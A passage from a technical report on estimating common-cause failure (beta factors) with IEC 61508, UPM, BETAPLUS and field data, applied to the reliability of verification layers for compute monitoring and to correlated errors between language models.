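S is 30 + 28 = 58, so β for undetected failures is 2 percent. The system passes the balance test because its two weakest groups have three points each, which is more than one-twentieth of S (2.9).

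If the self-tests run every ten minutes, Z is 0, S_D is also 58 and β_D is 2 percent. If they run more than once a minute, and the plant shuts down when they find a fault, Z is 2.0 and

S_D = 30 × 3 + 28 = 118

The value of β_D is then 1 percent. Running the tests every three minutes lowers Z to 1.0 and S_D to 88, but β_D is still 1 percent.

For equipment that waits for an emergency, this credit may be worth less than it seems. Suppose each channel has one dangerous failure per million hours, and the self-tests detect 99 percent of them. Staff repair a detected failure in eight hours, while an undetected one waits for the annual test, which is half a year away on average. In IEC's formula for the average probability of failure on demand, shared undetected failures contribute

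0.02 × 10⁻⁸ × 4,388 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁷

where 4,388 hours is half a year plus the repair time. Shared detected failures contribute

0.01 × (9.9 × 10⁻⁷) × 8 ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻⁷

Without the credit, β_D would be 2 percent and the second figure would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Halving β_D lowers the total by only about 8 percent, because most of the risk comes from the few failures that the self-tests miss. The score for those failures is still S, which faster self-tests don't improve.

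### The step effect

Because the table has only four rows, a system can improve a good deal without changing its β. Suppose the engineers in the example train their maintainers (5 points), route the signal cables separately (3 points), and discuss common-cause failures in their design reviews (3 points). S rises from 58 to 69, but β for undetected failures is still 2 percent. If they then write a procedure for investigating component failures (1.5 points), S rises to 70.5 and β falls to 1 percent. This last change halves the estimated rate of shared undetected failures, although each of the earlier changes earned more points.

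For detected failures, S_D is 118 before any of these changes if the self-tests run more than once a minute. Training the maintainers adds 6 points, including the half-point in the X column, which the tests triple. The new score of 124 crosses a threshold and halves β_D to 0.5 percent. The same training leaves β unchanged because the score for undetected failures doesn't cross a threshold.

IEC provides four examples of its own, in which one pair of channels is identical and the other is diverse, with different technologies, designers, testers and maintainers. Each pair appears once with the best self-testing and once with none that earns credit. For the groups unrelated to diversity, IEC used half the available points:

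| System | X | Y | S | β | S_D with Z = 2 | β_D with Z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical channels | 21.0 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 5% | 86.5 | 1% |
| Diverse channels | 33.5 | 25.5 | 59.0 | 2% | 126.0 | 0.5% |

The β for undetected failures is 5 percent for the identical channels and 2 percent for the diverse ones, but the identical channels are only half a point short of the 2 percent band. If both systems had another half point for some unrelated measure, both would get 2 percent, and diversity would have no effect on this β. Nobody can judge a safety system to the nearest half point, so an engineer whose score is close to a threshold should report the β values on both sides of it.

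The bands do show how coarse the estimate is, since the choice is among 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, whereas UPM's 0.051 looks more precise than the judgements behind it. Small disagreements also don't change the result when the score is well inside a band. The drawback is greatest when engineers use the form to choose improvements, because they have a reason to pick the cheapest measure that crosses the next threshold and no reason to go further.

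Many engineers may not complete the form. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), guidance from a cross-industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, says that people typically use the most conservative values of β without a proper evaluation. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, finds that the method often produces conservative estimates, which can lead to unnecessary safety features that add cost and complexity. The Norwegian level transmitters suggest the opposite, so whether the form gives a conservative value depends on the equipment.

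### The correction for voting

Like the basic beta-factor model, the 2000 edition uses the same β however many channels a system has, although two of its questions give a little credit for extra channels. A system that needs only one working channel scores 1.5 points if it has three channels and 2.5 if it has four or more.

The 2010 edition multiplies β by a factor that depends on the voting arrangement. When at least one of two channels must work, β needs no correction. When at least two of three must work, the factor is 1.5, because a shared cause that disables any two channels defeats the arrangement even if the third still works. This factor may explain why the number of questions dropped from 39 to 37, since it would make the two questions about extra channels unnecessary.

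The 61508 Association gives the example of a shutdown system with three pressure transmitters, of which two must work. The correction raises β for the transmitters from 10 to 15 percent, which is above the highest value in the band table, and β for the three input modules from 2 to 3 percent. The probability that the whole system fails on demand rises from 0.00129 to 0.00140. The increase is modest because the two valves, whose β does not change, contribute 0.00105 of that probability.

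A verifier who acted only when at least two of three layers raised an alarm would face the same penalty. This rule reduces false alarms, but if two layers share a weakness, both can miss a violation that the third detects, and the verifier then won't act.

### The machinery standards and BETAPLUS

Machine builders have two related standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1. According to ReeR Safety's *CCF evaluation for redundant architectures*, a manufacturer's guide, ISO 13849-1 lists ten measures against common-cause failure, about a quarter as many as the questions in Annex D. Designers need such measures for control systems in categories 2, 3 and 4. The standard also has to suit a wide range of equipment. DGUV's *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019) illustrates it with electromechanical, fluid-powered, electronic and programmable controls, and with mixtures of these. A short list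 of general measures is easier to apply to such a range than questions about circuit boards, but it gives the designer less detail about any one technology.

BETAPLUS is more finely graded than Annex D. According to *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to the handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, the engineer scores each answer from 0 to 100 percent of its maximum. Separating all signal cables earns up to 15 points in column A and 52 in column B, so an engineer who judged the separation to be 80 percent complete could claim 12 and about 42 points, while the same cables would earn none in Annex D.

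BETAPLUS also gives more points for greater separation. Channels on separate circuit boards can earn 85 and 55 points, those in separate racks 90 and 60, and those in separate rooms or buildings 95 and 65. In Annex D, a logic subsystem earns no more for separate buildings than for separate cabinets, although a fire could destroy two cabinets in one room. The extra credit in BETAPLUS is small, raising the maximum from 140 points for separate boards to 160 for separate buildings.

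Partial scores let an engineer record an improvement that Annex D would ignore, but they need finer judgement. Two assessors who agree that some cables run together may still disagree over whether to award 60 or 80 percent. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* notes that a software package is available to convert the answers into β. An engineer can complete Annex D by hand, however, and check every step.

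## Where the scores came from, and whether they may be added

An engineer who fills in one of these forms can check the addition but has to take the scores on trust. Zitrou, citing Humphreys's 1987 paper, traces the relative weights of UPM's eight sub-factors to discussions with engineers. The developers also fitted the scores to an accepted range for β, so failure records influenced the scores only through that range.

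### What the limits decide

The range determines more than the best and worst results. UPM's highest β, 0.302, is 296 times its lowest, and four steps of roughly equal ratio separate the two, so each step has to divide the score by about 4.1. A system with a C for everything is halfway along this scale, and its β is

√(0.302 × 0.00102) = 0.0175

This matches the score table, and nobody needed to observe an average system to obtain it. If the developers had kept the equal steps but used the lower limit of Humphreys's own method, 0.01 percent, the same system would have a β of 0.0055, less than a third as high. The estimate for an ordinary system therefore depends on the lower limit chosen for the best ones.

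A β from the form is therefore not a measured probability, but it can support some comparisons between designs. If one design has better separation than another and the same grades elsewhere, it should have the lower β whatever the scores are, provided that the extra separation does no harm. If the better separation comes with a worse safety culture, the ranking depends on the scores, which reflect the opinions of the engineers who supplied them. The form also records the grades and the reasons for them, which are useful even to a reader who ignores the total.

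Zitrou accepts expert judgement, since common-cause failures are too rare for analysts to do without it, but she wants analysts to gather it in a structured and documented way. Other people should be able to inspect and repeat the process, and it should treat all experts equally and encourage them to state their true opinions. New weights for verification layers would need at least as much care, because the engineers behind UPM could draw on experience of real plants, whereas nobody has run a verification regime for AI computing.

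### What a sum assumes

In UPM, β is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈)/50,000, where each score s depends on only one grade. Improving separation from A to B takes 1,820 points off the sum, which lowers β by 0.036 whatever the other grades are.

Zitrou examines this assumption with multiattribute value theory, a branch of decision analysis for comparing options on several criteria at once. She treats each possible set of eight grades as an option and prefers those with a lower β. A sum can represent such preferences only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that when designs share some grades and differ on the rest, the order of preference among them doesn't depend on what the shared grades are. For example, if a certain gain in redundancy makes up for a certain loss of safety culture in a system that nobody has analysed, it must also do so in a system that engineers have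 analysed thoroughly. She gives three cases in which she thinks engineers would expect this independence to fail.

One case is that same trade between redundancy and safety culture. Where nobody has done a formal analysis, she supposes that a large improvement in redundancy could make up for a fall in safety culture from a high grade to a low one. Where engineers have done a thorough analysis, she presumes that they have already considered redundancy and diversity and found the present design best. More of either would then help less, so the system with the good safety culture would be better. UPM cannot represent this change. Whatever the grade for analysis, redundancy in A with safety culture in D scores 1,770 points, and redundancy in B+ with safety culture in A scores nearly the same, at 1,713.

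Her reason is not very convincing. Studying two identical pumps doesn't make them any less alike, and diversity is most valuable against causes that no study foresaw. But the conclusion may be right for a different reason. Analysis and diversity both protect mainly against equipment faults, while a good safety culture protects against people's mistakes. Once analysis has removed most of the equipment faults, diversity adds less protection, but safety culture adds about as much as before.

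Zitrou also considers analysis and understanding, arguing that a study of dependent failures adds little to the safety of a simple, standard system but a good deal to that of a complex or novel one. In UPM, raising analysis from A to D lowers β by 0.0345 for both kinds of system. One could object that analysis is less effective on a novel system because the analysts have less experience to guide them. That would reverse the direction of the effect, but her argument would still hold because the value of analysis would still depend on understanding.

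Her argument about understanding and operator interaction is the easiest to accept. Without written procedures, staff who know a simple system well may manage safely, but staff facing an unfamiliar one will have to improvise. The worst grade for operator interaction adds 3,000 points in both cases.

Strictly, the two cases about understanding do not violate preferential independence, which concerns how a third sub-factor affects a trade between two others. Suppose thorough analysis and good understanding each halve the number of shared failures. Of 100 shared failures, whichever is applied first prevents 50, and the other then prevents only 25. The value of each depends on the other, but their effects multiply. Since logarithms turn a product into a sum, an additive form with different scores could still rank every design correctly.

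The cases about understanding are enough to show that the sum could not give the right β. This matters because analysts calculate with β, so they need its size as well as the ranking. If the case about redundancy and safety culture holds, no set of additive scores could get every ranking right either.

### An influence diagram in place of the sum

Zitrou represented these interactions with an influence diagram, a network in which arrows show which variables affect which others and probability distributions describe how strongly. *An influence diagram extension of the unified partial method* (Zitrou, Bedford and Walls, 2007) later presented the approach in a journal. The example is the emergency diesel generators that supply a nuclear plant when its normal power fails.

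The diagram keeps UPM's headings and its grades from A to E, but drops redundancy and keeps only diversity under the first heading. Arrows run from these defences to six root causes (design, human actions, faults inside a component, maintenance, procedures and the external environment) and to three coupling factors (shared hardware, operation and environment). If rᵢ is the rate of failures from root cause i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that such a failure spreads through coupling factor j, the rate of common-cause failures is

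λ_CCF = Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ pᵢⱼ

For example, if maintenance errors caused ten failures a year, and one in five spread because the generators shared procedures, those errors would add two common-cause failures a year.

Six nuclear experts decided where the arrows should go at a one-day workshop in Bristol in September 2004. Three had experience in probabilistic safety assessment, two in failure data, particularly for diesels, and one in common-cause failure. Each expert had about half an hour to draw arrows alone on a transparent sheet. They drew so many that Zitrou could hardly read the sheets, so she asked them to keep only the arrows for which they could think of practical examples. The group then discussed the disputed arrows and accepted the majority view unless the minority objected. Where disagreement remained, Zitrou decided herself and sent the experts her reasons for comment.

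The experts also judged how pairs of defences interact, and Zitrou put the question in terms of money. Suppose you would pay a certain amount to improve one defence by a grade while another is poor. Would you pay the same if the other were good? She sorted the pairs into three kinds:

- **Functional independence:** improving one defence has the same effect whatever the grade of the other.
- **Functional dependence:** the effect of each defence changes with every grade of the other. Analysis and understanding are related in this way.
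- **Threshold dependence:** the relation is lopsided. The effect of improving diversity depends on whether analysis is low (A or B), medium (C) or high (D or E). The effect of improving analysis depends on diversity only if the improvement moves analysis from one of these groups to another. Operator interaction depends on understanding in the same way.

A refusal to pay the same amount is hard to interpret. If diversity always halves the number of shared failures, it prevents fewer of them once analysis has made them rare, so an expert could reasonably pay less for it without believing in any special interaction between the two.

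Putting numbers on the diagram was the work of a single expert, who completed a long questionnaire. For each root cause, the expert imagined a system with a C for every relevant defence and gave low, middle and high estimates of the failure rate. The expert then estimated the ratio by which the rate would fall if one defence improved to a D. Zitrou extended these answers to all the other grades with the formula

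rate = base rate × φ₁^(x₁−3) × φ₂^(x₂−3) × …

where x runs from 1 for an A to 5 for an E, φ is the ratio for one step, and extra factors represent the interactions. If φ is 0.5, improving a defence from C to E cuts the rate to a quarter, and letting it slip from C to A quadruples the rate. The formula saves a great deal of questioning. Four defences affect human failures, for example, and their grades can combine in 625 ways. Zitrou, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Bayes geometric scaling model for common cause failure rates*, later proposed the formula as a model in its own right.

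This model multiplies the effects of defences even when it treats them as independent. Zitrou's charts show that diversity prevents fewer common-cause failures per hour when analysis is good, but they would show this even if the two defences did not interact.

### How the two rankings differ

To compare the methods, Zitrou started with a system rated A on every defence and raised one defence at a time to E. The table gives UPM's β and the diagram's common-cause failure rate after each change, as a share of the starting value.

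| Defence raised from A to E | β remaining in UPM | Failure rate remaining in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 88% | 22% |
| Analysis | 88% | 43% |
| Operator interaction | 80% | 54% |
| Environmental testing | 92% | 54% |
| Safety culture | 90% | 57% |
| Diversity | 88% | 69% |
| Environmental control | 88% | 75% |
| Separation | 84% | 77% |

No single improvement lowers UPM's β by more than 20 percent, because the other seven scores do not change. In the diagram, better understanding alone removes 78 percent of common-cause failures. Separation falls from the second most effective defence in UPM to the least effective in the diagram, while environmental testing rises from last to joint third.

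The root causes explain much of this. Better separation cuts common-cause failures from the external environment by two-thirds, but those make up less than 5 percent of all common-cause failures in the worst system. Human actions and faults inside components account for 81 percent, and better understanding prevents most failures of both kinds.

The diagram's figures also support the case about redundancy and safety culture, at least for diversity. In the worst system, raising diversity to E prevents about 18 common-cause failures per million hours, and raising safety culture to E prevents about 24. If analysis is already at E, raising safety culture still prevents about 23, but raising diversity prevents little more than one, because analysis has removed most of the failures that diversity would have stopped. The trade-off between diversity and safety culture therefore depends heavily on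 the level of analysis, as Zitrou argued.

But these figures extrapolate from one person's opinions. Raising safety culture from A to E cuts maintenance failures to 0.2 percent of their original rate. The expert estimated only the step from C to D, as a nearly fivefold cut, and the model repeats that cut for all four steps. Some combinations of answers also implied that a better defence would make the system worse. Zitrou corrected these mostly by adjusting the interaction factors, the part of the model that was supposed to improve on UPM.

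The comparison also mixes two quantities. UPM gives the fraction of failures that are shared, while the diagram gives the number of shared failures per hour. Zitrou connects them by assuming that the total failure rate stays the same. But in her diagram, understanding acts only on root causes, so it prevents single failures as well as shared ones. The defence with the largest effect on the failure rate could therefore have little effect on β.

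Zitrou presents the model as a test of feasibility and did not check its predictions against failure records. She took her root causes and coupling factors from an international database of common-cause failures, but its reports do not record how good a plant's defences were and do not always include single failures. She makes a good case that defences interact, but does not show that the diagram's numbers are closer to the truth than UPM's. Other analysts have since brought causes into methods that rely on failure counts. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) discuss one that uses failure causes to estimate common-cause parameters in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*.

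### Whether two analysts would agree

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave ten teams the same set of problems about the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The exercise belonged to a series meant to assess the uncertainties in reliability methods and eventually to agree on common procedures, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). Poucet (1991) reviewed it in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, along with three other exercises on systems reliability, human reliability and event sequences.

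One contractor's account, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), says that the right method depends on the purpose of the analysis and on the data. It also warns of two errors analysts can make when they apply data to a system with a different degree of redundancy, both of which make the results extremely pessimistic. *Dependency Analysis Guidance*, by the Nordic-German Working Group on Common Cause Failure Analysis, describes another benchmark, in which the interpretation of the data mattered significantly.

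These exercises concerned whole analyses, in which people can differ over methods and data as well as the state of the plant. The European one also predates both UPM and IEC 61508. No comparable test of agreement between users of either checklist has been found, so it is unclear whether two engineers scoring the same system would get similar values of β.

The score tables do show how much disagreement between assessors would matter. If one assessor gives a system a C for everything and a stricter colleague gives it a B for everything, UPM's β is 0.0175 for the first and 0.073 for the second. Random errors do not cancel out, because a grade one step too harsh adds more points than a grade one step too lenient removes. If the right grade were always C, and an assessor were equally likely to give a B or a D each time, the average β would be 0.039, more than twice the right answer. In Annex D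 of IEC 61508, two engineers who use the same column cannot differ by more than a factor of ten, however much they disagree about the system, because the scale is short.

A test of agreement would be fairly easy to run and would need no failure data. Before building a verification regime, its designers could give ten assessors the same drawings and procedures and compare their grades. Close agreement would show that the questions are clear, but not that the scores are right, since every assessor would use the same scores.

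### Why engineers use the form anyway

UPM's defenders can reply that most engineers lack what the alternatives require. Methods based on counts need failure records, and the influence diagram took a workshop with six experts and a long questionnaire to describe one type of generator. Zitrou herself credits UPM with bringing design and operation into the estimate, and with a standard procedure that others can review. She also kept most of its headings and grades, so she objects mainly to the arithmetic.

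The claim that UPM is transparent is only partly right. A reviewer who doubts a B for separation can inspect the plant, but nothing there will show whether a B should be worth 580 points.

The checklist can be used by non-specialists, which is an advantage if the new system resembles those the experts had in mind when they set the scores. Adding the scores probably does little harm when designs differ by only a grade or two, because a sum can approximate a more complicated relationship over a short range.

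Adding the scores does the most harm when one weakness cancels the benefit of other defences, and a non-specialist may not notice this. If the host's staff can switch off both the network taps and the power meters, buying the two from different vendors gives no protection against the staff, yet the diversity still counts in full toward the sum. An override rule would prevent this by letting one shared element set a minimum β however good the other scores are, but the result would no longer be a simple sum.

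## What field data and diversity experiments show

Analysts can test a checklist directly by comparing its β with the β from failure records for the same equipment, but few such comparisons exist. They can still use records from oil and gas installations and nuclear plants to check whether the checklists give values of about the right size, and software experiments show how much protection diversity provides.

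### Valves, detectors and transmitters in Norway

Hauge and colleagues reviewed 12,000 maintenance notifications covering three to four years at each of six installations. For each installation, they spent three to five days with the operator's specialists, classifying the failures and looking for shared causes. They counted only dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed. The table compares the β values they suggested with those in the PDS project's 2013 handbook. The range comes from the three estimators described earlier for level transmitters.

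| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in shared events | Range of estimates | Suggested β | Handbook β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 10–24% | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 13–23% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 36–52% | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11–22% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 16–27% | 15% | 7% |
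| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15–29% | 15% | 7% |
| Level transmitters | 54 | 13 | 13–24% | 15% | 6% |
| Pressure transmitters | 44 | 13 | 19–30% | 15% | 6% |
| Temperature and flow transmitters | 14 | 6 | 33–43% | 15% | 6% |

Every suggested value is at least twice the handbook's and exceeds 10 percent, the highest the IEC 61508 checklist can give for sensors and valves before any correction for voting. The difference can make a design unacceptable. In the earlier example, two channels that each fail one time in 100 met the limit for integrity level 3 with a β of 5 percent, but would not with a β of 12 percent.

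More than half of the shutdown-valve failures in shared events came from three design mistakes. Poorly designed hydraulic connections made 19 valves close too slowly. Another 11 valves were a type that opens on failure, installed where valves needed to close on failure. Six more were unfit for their intended use and degraded immediately. Putting these valves in separate rooms or giving them to separate maintenance crews would not have helped, but using valves of different designs might have.

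Individual installations also differed widely from the average. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5 to 40 percent. On one installation, every dangerous fire-damper failure was part of a shared event, while others had no shared events for some kinds of equipment. Some of this variation must be chance, since the 12 shutdown-valve events average only two per installation. But if much of it reflects real differences in design and maintenance, a single industry-wide β is a poor guide, and a checklist that could predict which installations would do badly would be very useful.

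It is still unclear whether any checklist can do this. Hauge and colleagues used these events to set the weights in their own checklists, so the same events cannot be used to test those weights. For a fair test, assessors would have to score other installations without seeing their failure records, then check whether the installations with the worst scores had the highest β.

### How much judgement the estimates contain

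Even with these records, the analyst has to choose an estimator. The two estimators that gave 24 and 13 percent for level transmitters give 24 and 10 percent for shutdown valves, and the 10 percent figure would just about fit under IEC's ceiling.

Hauge and colleagues then adjusted the results, giving most weight to the PDS estimate. For fire dampers that estimate was 37 percent, which they found so high that they suggested 20 percent instead. They lowered the detector values slightly, partly because PDS had traditionally used similar values for fire and gas detectors. Temperature and flow transmitters had only two shared events between them, so they gave these the same value as the other transmitters, which was less than half the value estimated from their own records.

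Decisions about which failures to include can matter even more. At one installation, 34 flame detectors of an old type had failed without raising an alarm, and the operator replaced the whole type. Hauge and colleagues left these failures out, although they note that poor design could have made them a common-cause event. Including them would have raised the share of flame-detector failures that belonged to shared events from 35 percent (8 of 23) to 74 percent (42 of 57).

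Including valves that work alone raises the estimates, and counting only failures found in the same test lowers them. Some operators tested pressure safety valves by listening for them to open, and recorded a failure if the area was too noisy to tell. The suggested values are probably better than the handbook's, which came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data, but they still depend on many decisions by the analysts.

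The causes of the failures give a rough check on the checklists' weights. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues attributed 45 percent of the shared-cause problem to design, 35 percent to operation and maintenance, and 20 percent to the environment. If we group the sub-factors of the Unified Partial Method (UPM) in the same way, their shares of the worst possible score are about 50, 30 and 20 percent. In IEC 61508, the corresponding shares of the points are 50, 20 and 30 percent. UPM's proportions are surprisingly close to those for the valves, given that its scores came from discussions about other kinds of equipment.

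This is only weak support for UPM. Hauge and colleagues divided the causes partly by subjective weighting, and the shares vary with the equipment. Among the equipment groups with enough data, design accounts for 35 to 50 percent and the environment for 15 to 35 percent. A frequent cause of failure may also be hard to prevent, and a defence against it would then deserve fewer points than the cause's share of past failures suggests.

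The study did not cover logic units, because none of the installations had labelled them well enough to count their failures. It cannot show whether IEC's lower values for electronics, between 1 and 5 percent for undetected failures, are realistic. This gap matters to a verifier because many of the proposed instruments would be closer to electronics than to valves.

### UPM against counts from nuclear plants

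British analysts had a good opportunity to test UPM when they looked for a replacement for the gas-cooled reactors. But Rowlands and El-Shanawany compared UPM with alpha factors by listing each method's features, without calculating both for the same components. Alpha factors did better on most criteria. They come from operating experience, can differ by component type, and let the analyst calculate the probability of losing any number of components. Both methods were easy to use.

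The numerical evidence comes from two earlier studies that Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite. One found that UPM gave significantly higher probabilities of common-cause failure than the multiple Greek letter model, an extension of the beta-factor model that uses plant data. The other examined emergency diesel generators and similar systems, and suggested that three of UPM's weights might need adjusting. So UPM looks pessimistic in the first comparison, while the Norwegian data make IEC's checklist look optimistic. Both could be true, since the two checklists have very different ranges and the studies covered different equipment.

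Alpha factors have their own difficulty when records are short, as Rowlands and El-Shanawany illustrate with invented figures for a group of four components. Of 14 failure events, 11 involve one component, two involve two, one involves three, and none involves all four. Simple division gives an alpha factor of zero for the loss of all four, which nobody would believe. A Bayesian analyst combines the counts with a prior, meaning an assumption about the answer before seeing the data. With a flat prior, which adds one imaginary event to each of the four categories, the estimate is

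(0 + 1)/(14 + 4) = 0.056

The 5.6 percent comes entirely from the prior, because the records contain no such event. An analyst who chose a different prior would get a different answer and would have little data to support it.

### Why the event database cannot test the scores

Nuclear regulators have tried to overcome the shortage by pooling their records. The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which began in 1994, now covers countries that operate about 48 percent of the world's nuclear power units. Its database holds 2,197 events, according to *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026). Every redundant component failed in 173 of these events, and at least two but not all failed in another 267. In the remaining 80 percent, at most one component failed completely, and the others were degraded or beginning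 to fail.

Lindberg could not apply UPM to this database because it does not record the defences that an assessor has to grade, a gap that Zitrou had also met. The database records a description, the causes and the corrective action for each event, and details such as the manufacturer, group size and test interval for each group of components. An assessor might work out some grades from this, but not how well the plant trained its staff or whether engineers had studied dependent failures.

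Chatri and colleagues describe an attempt to recover some of the missing information. In three workshops, analysts looked for signs of poor safety culture in the event reports and weighted each sign by how certain they were of it. The weights ranged from 1, if the report stated the sign outright, to 0.1, if the report gave it only slight support. They analysed 142 events, about 7 percent of the database. Staff actions and inadequate procedures caused about 77 percent of these events, and poor work planning was the most frequent weakness.

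The workshops can help a plant manager decide what to improve, but they cannot show how many points a checklist should assign to safety culture. To set that number, analysts would also need to know about plants without shared failures. If work planning is just as poor at those plants, finding it in the event reports is not evidence that poor planning affects β.

The database does support some of the checklists' priorities. Chatri and colleagues report that human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects, are the main cause of events in which every component fails. This fits UPM's high score for operator interaction. They also point out that the same people often perform the same procedure on every redundant component, so using different staff for tests and maintenance can be an effective defence. The 2000 edition of IEC 61508 gives this defence only 2.5 of a logic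 subsystem's 100 points.

The database has few of the events that matter most for verification layers. It contains only ten events in digital control equipment. Every redundant component failed in five of these, compared with 8 percent of events overall, though ten events are too few for a reliable estimate. Another nine events affected different types of component, which is the closest parallel to a shared weakness in a chip and a power meter. Chatri and colleagues say such events typically involve subtle dependencies, such as electrical power systems or connected piping, and hope to estimate probabilities from them once they have more data.

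### Alpha factors that take account of causes

An ordinary alpha factor is an average over all causes, so it doesn't change when a plant removes one of them. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, examined alternatives for the US nuclear regulator and preferred the partial alpha factor model. It builds the estimate from separate coupling factors, much as a checklist builds β from sub-factors:

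α′ₖ = Σ γᵢ αₖ,ᵢ

Here γᵢ is the proportion of failures that could spread through coupling factor i, and αₖ,ᵢ is the proportion of those that disable k components. The analyst includes only the coupling factors that the components share.

Suppose 30 percent of the failures in a pair of pumps could spread through shared maintenance, and one in ten of those disables both. Another 50 percent could spread through shared design, and one in 25 of those disables both. The alpha factor for losing both pumps is

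0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.05

If the plant gives each pump its own maintenance crew and procedures, the first term disappears and the estimate falls to 0.02. Unlike UPM's points, each term is a fraction of failures that analysts could in principle count. But the sum is correct only if each failure can spread through only one coupling factor. Otherwise, the sum may include the same failure twice.

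In their 2026 review of the closely related causal alpha factor method, Wishart and colleagues found no one-to-one match between causes and coupling factors in 434 American events. The American database also allows only one cause for each failure. In their example, a pump fails because of humidity after maintenance staff left its control cabinet unsealed and a steam leak filled the room. The cause could be recorded as environment, maintenance or whatever caused the leak.

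Analysts sometimes label the cause of a single event inconsistently. In one case, the record of the shared event lists an installation error as the cause, but the records of the two individual failures list an inadequate procedure. The method counts installation errors as design causes and inadequate procedures as human causes, so the choice of label affects the estimates for both categories.

Dividing the data by cause still helps to identify extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake, as an outlier. Its alpha factor for losing both components of a pair is 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. Wishart and colleagues conclude that analysts should exclude such events from the common-cause estimate and model them as consequences of the storm or blockage. The same advice applies to a known shared part in a fault tree.

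The division also leaves very little data in each category. About a quarter of the estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper limit is more than 20 times the median. For 5 percent of them, it is above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop all estimates with error factors above 20, and suggest that analysts who need those values get them another way, such as by asking experts. After decades of collecting data, the nuclear industry would still use expert judgement for the most detailed questions about causes, and a verification regime would start with far less data.

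### Programs written by separate teams

Both checklists give credit for diversity. The Norwegian design errors suggest that some credit is reasonable, but they cannot show how much, because nobody installed a second design beside the first for comparison. Researchers can make that comparison in software experiments, where it is easy to run many versions of a program on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the best-known experiment of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass an acceptance test before Knight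 and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

The programs were reliable individually. The average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and six versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions had failed independently. Different programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

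The results also give a rough estimate for β of 0.02 (13/700), since an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs. An average pair would have shared less than one failure if the versions had been independent, and all 700 if they had been identical. Using separate programmers therefore removed most of the dependence in this experiment, and a checklist that gave substantial credit for it would have been right. Assuming complete independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 25.

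That 2 percent comes from one small program written by students, and it would be a mistake to apply it to other software. It is also an average over very unequal pairs, since any pair that included one of the six perfect versions had no joint failures. Because every team worked from the same specification, the experiment could not measure the effect of a mistake in it. If all the teams had implemented a wrong requirement, the comparison would have counted their answers as correct.

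The main coupling factor was the difficulty of the task, and using separate teams does not remove it. Suppose two companies write software to detect undeclared training, one using network traffic and the other using power readings. They may share no code or staff, but both could overlook the same unusual way of training a model because neither thought of it. They would still get full credit on a checklist item that covers only whether the teams were separate.

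### Models from different vendors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar doubt about giving credit for separate vendors. It compares the wrong answers that language models give to multiple-choice questions, mainly by measuring how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Unlike a count of all matching answers, this measure does not make two models look dependent merely because both are usually right.

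Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which supports giving some credit for using different vendors. But errors were also substantially more correlated between more accurate models. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones could therefore reduce total errors but increase the proportion that are shared, and a checklist that scored only vendor names would not reflect this change.

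Part of the correlation may come from the questions. Some questions are harder for every model, and some wrong answers are closer to the right one, so accurate models may choose them more often. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the task can make systems fail together even when they have little else in common.

This agreement rate is not a β, because it is calculated only over questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If they are both wrong on 10 questions and give the same wrong answer to 9 of them, their agreement rate is 90 percent. If they are both wrong on 80 and give the same wrong answer to 40, their agreement rate is 50 percent, although they fail together eight times as often.

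A verifier who asks two models whether a violation has taken place needs to know what proportion of the violations missed by one model are also missed by the other. The verifier could measure this by giving both models the same records of staged violations. The rate at which the models agree when both are wrong would be useless here, because "no" is the only wrong answer when there is a violation, so the rate would always be 100%.

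## How the checklists have been rewritten for software and digital control

Three teams have adapted checklists to fields that the original forms were not made for. Shorthill and colleagues rewrote a checklist for software in nuclear plants, Govardhan Rao and colleagues extended one with railways in mind, and Hauge and colleagues wrote new ones for valves and detectors on oil and gas installations. Verification layers differ more from the equipment the original forms covered than any of these applications do, but anyone writing a checklist for them will face the same choices about questions, weights and limits.

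### New scores for software

Shorthill and colleagues wanted a β for the software in digital control systems, which Brand had left out of UPM and which has few failure records. They considered an older form on which the assessor scores each of 19 defences between 0 and 1, with lower scores for stronger defences, and multiplies the scores together. They rejected it because it can make β too low. If 18 defences are almost worthless, at 0.99 each, and the last is good, at 0.1, β is only 0.083.

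The software version keeps Humphreys and Brand's additive form and eight headings but changes what some of the headings mean. "Redundancy and diversity" now covers only how different the programs are, from A for identical software to E for completely different software. "Testing" now covers tests of the software in operation. The lowest possible β is still 0.001, but the highest rises from 0.3 to 0.999 because copies of one program may nearly always fail together.

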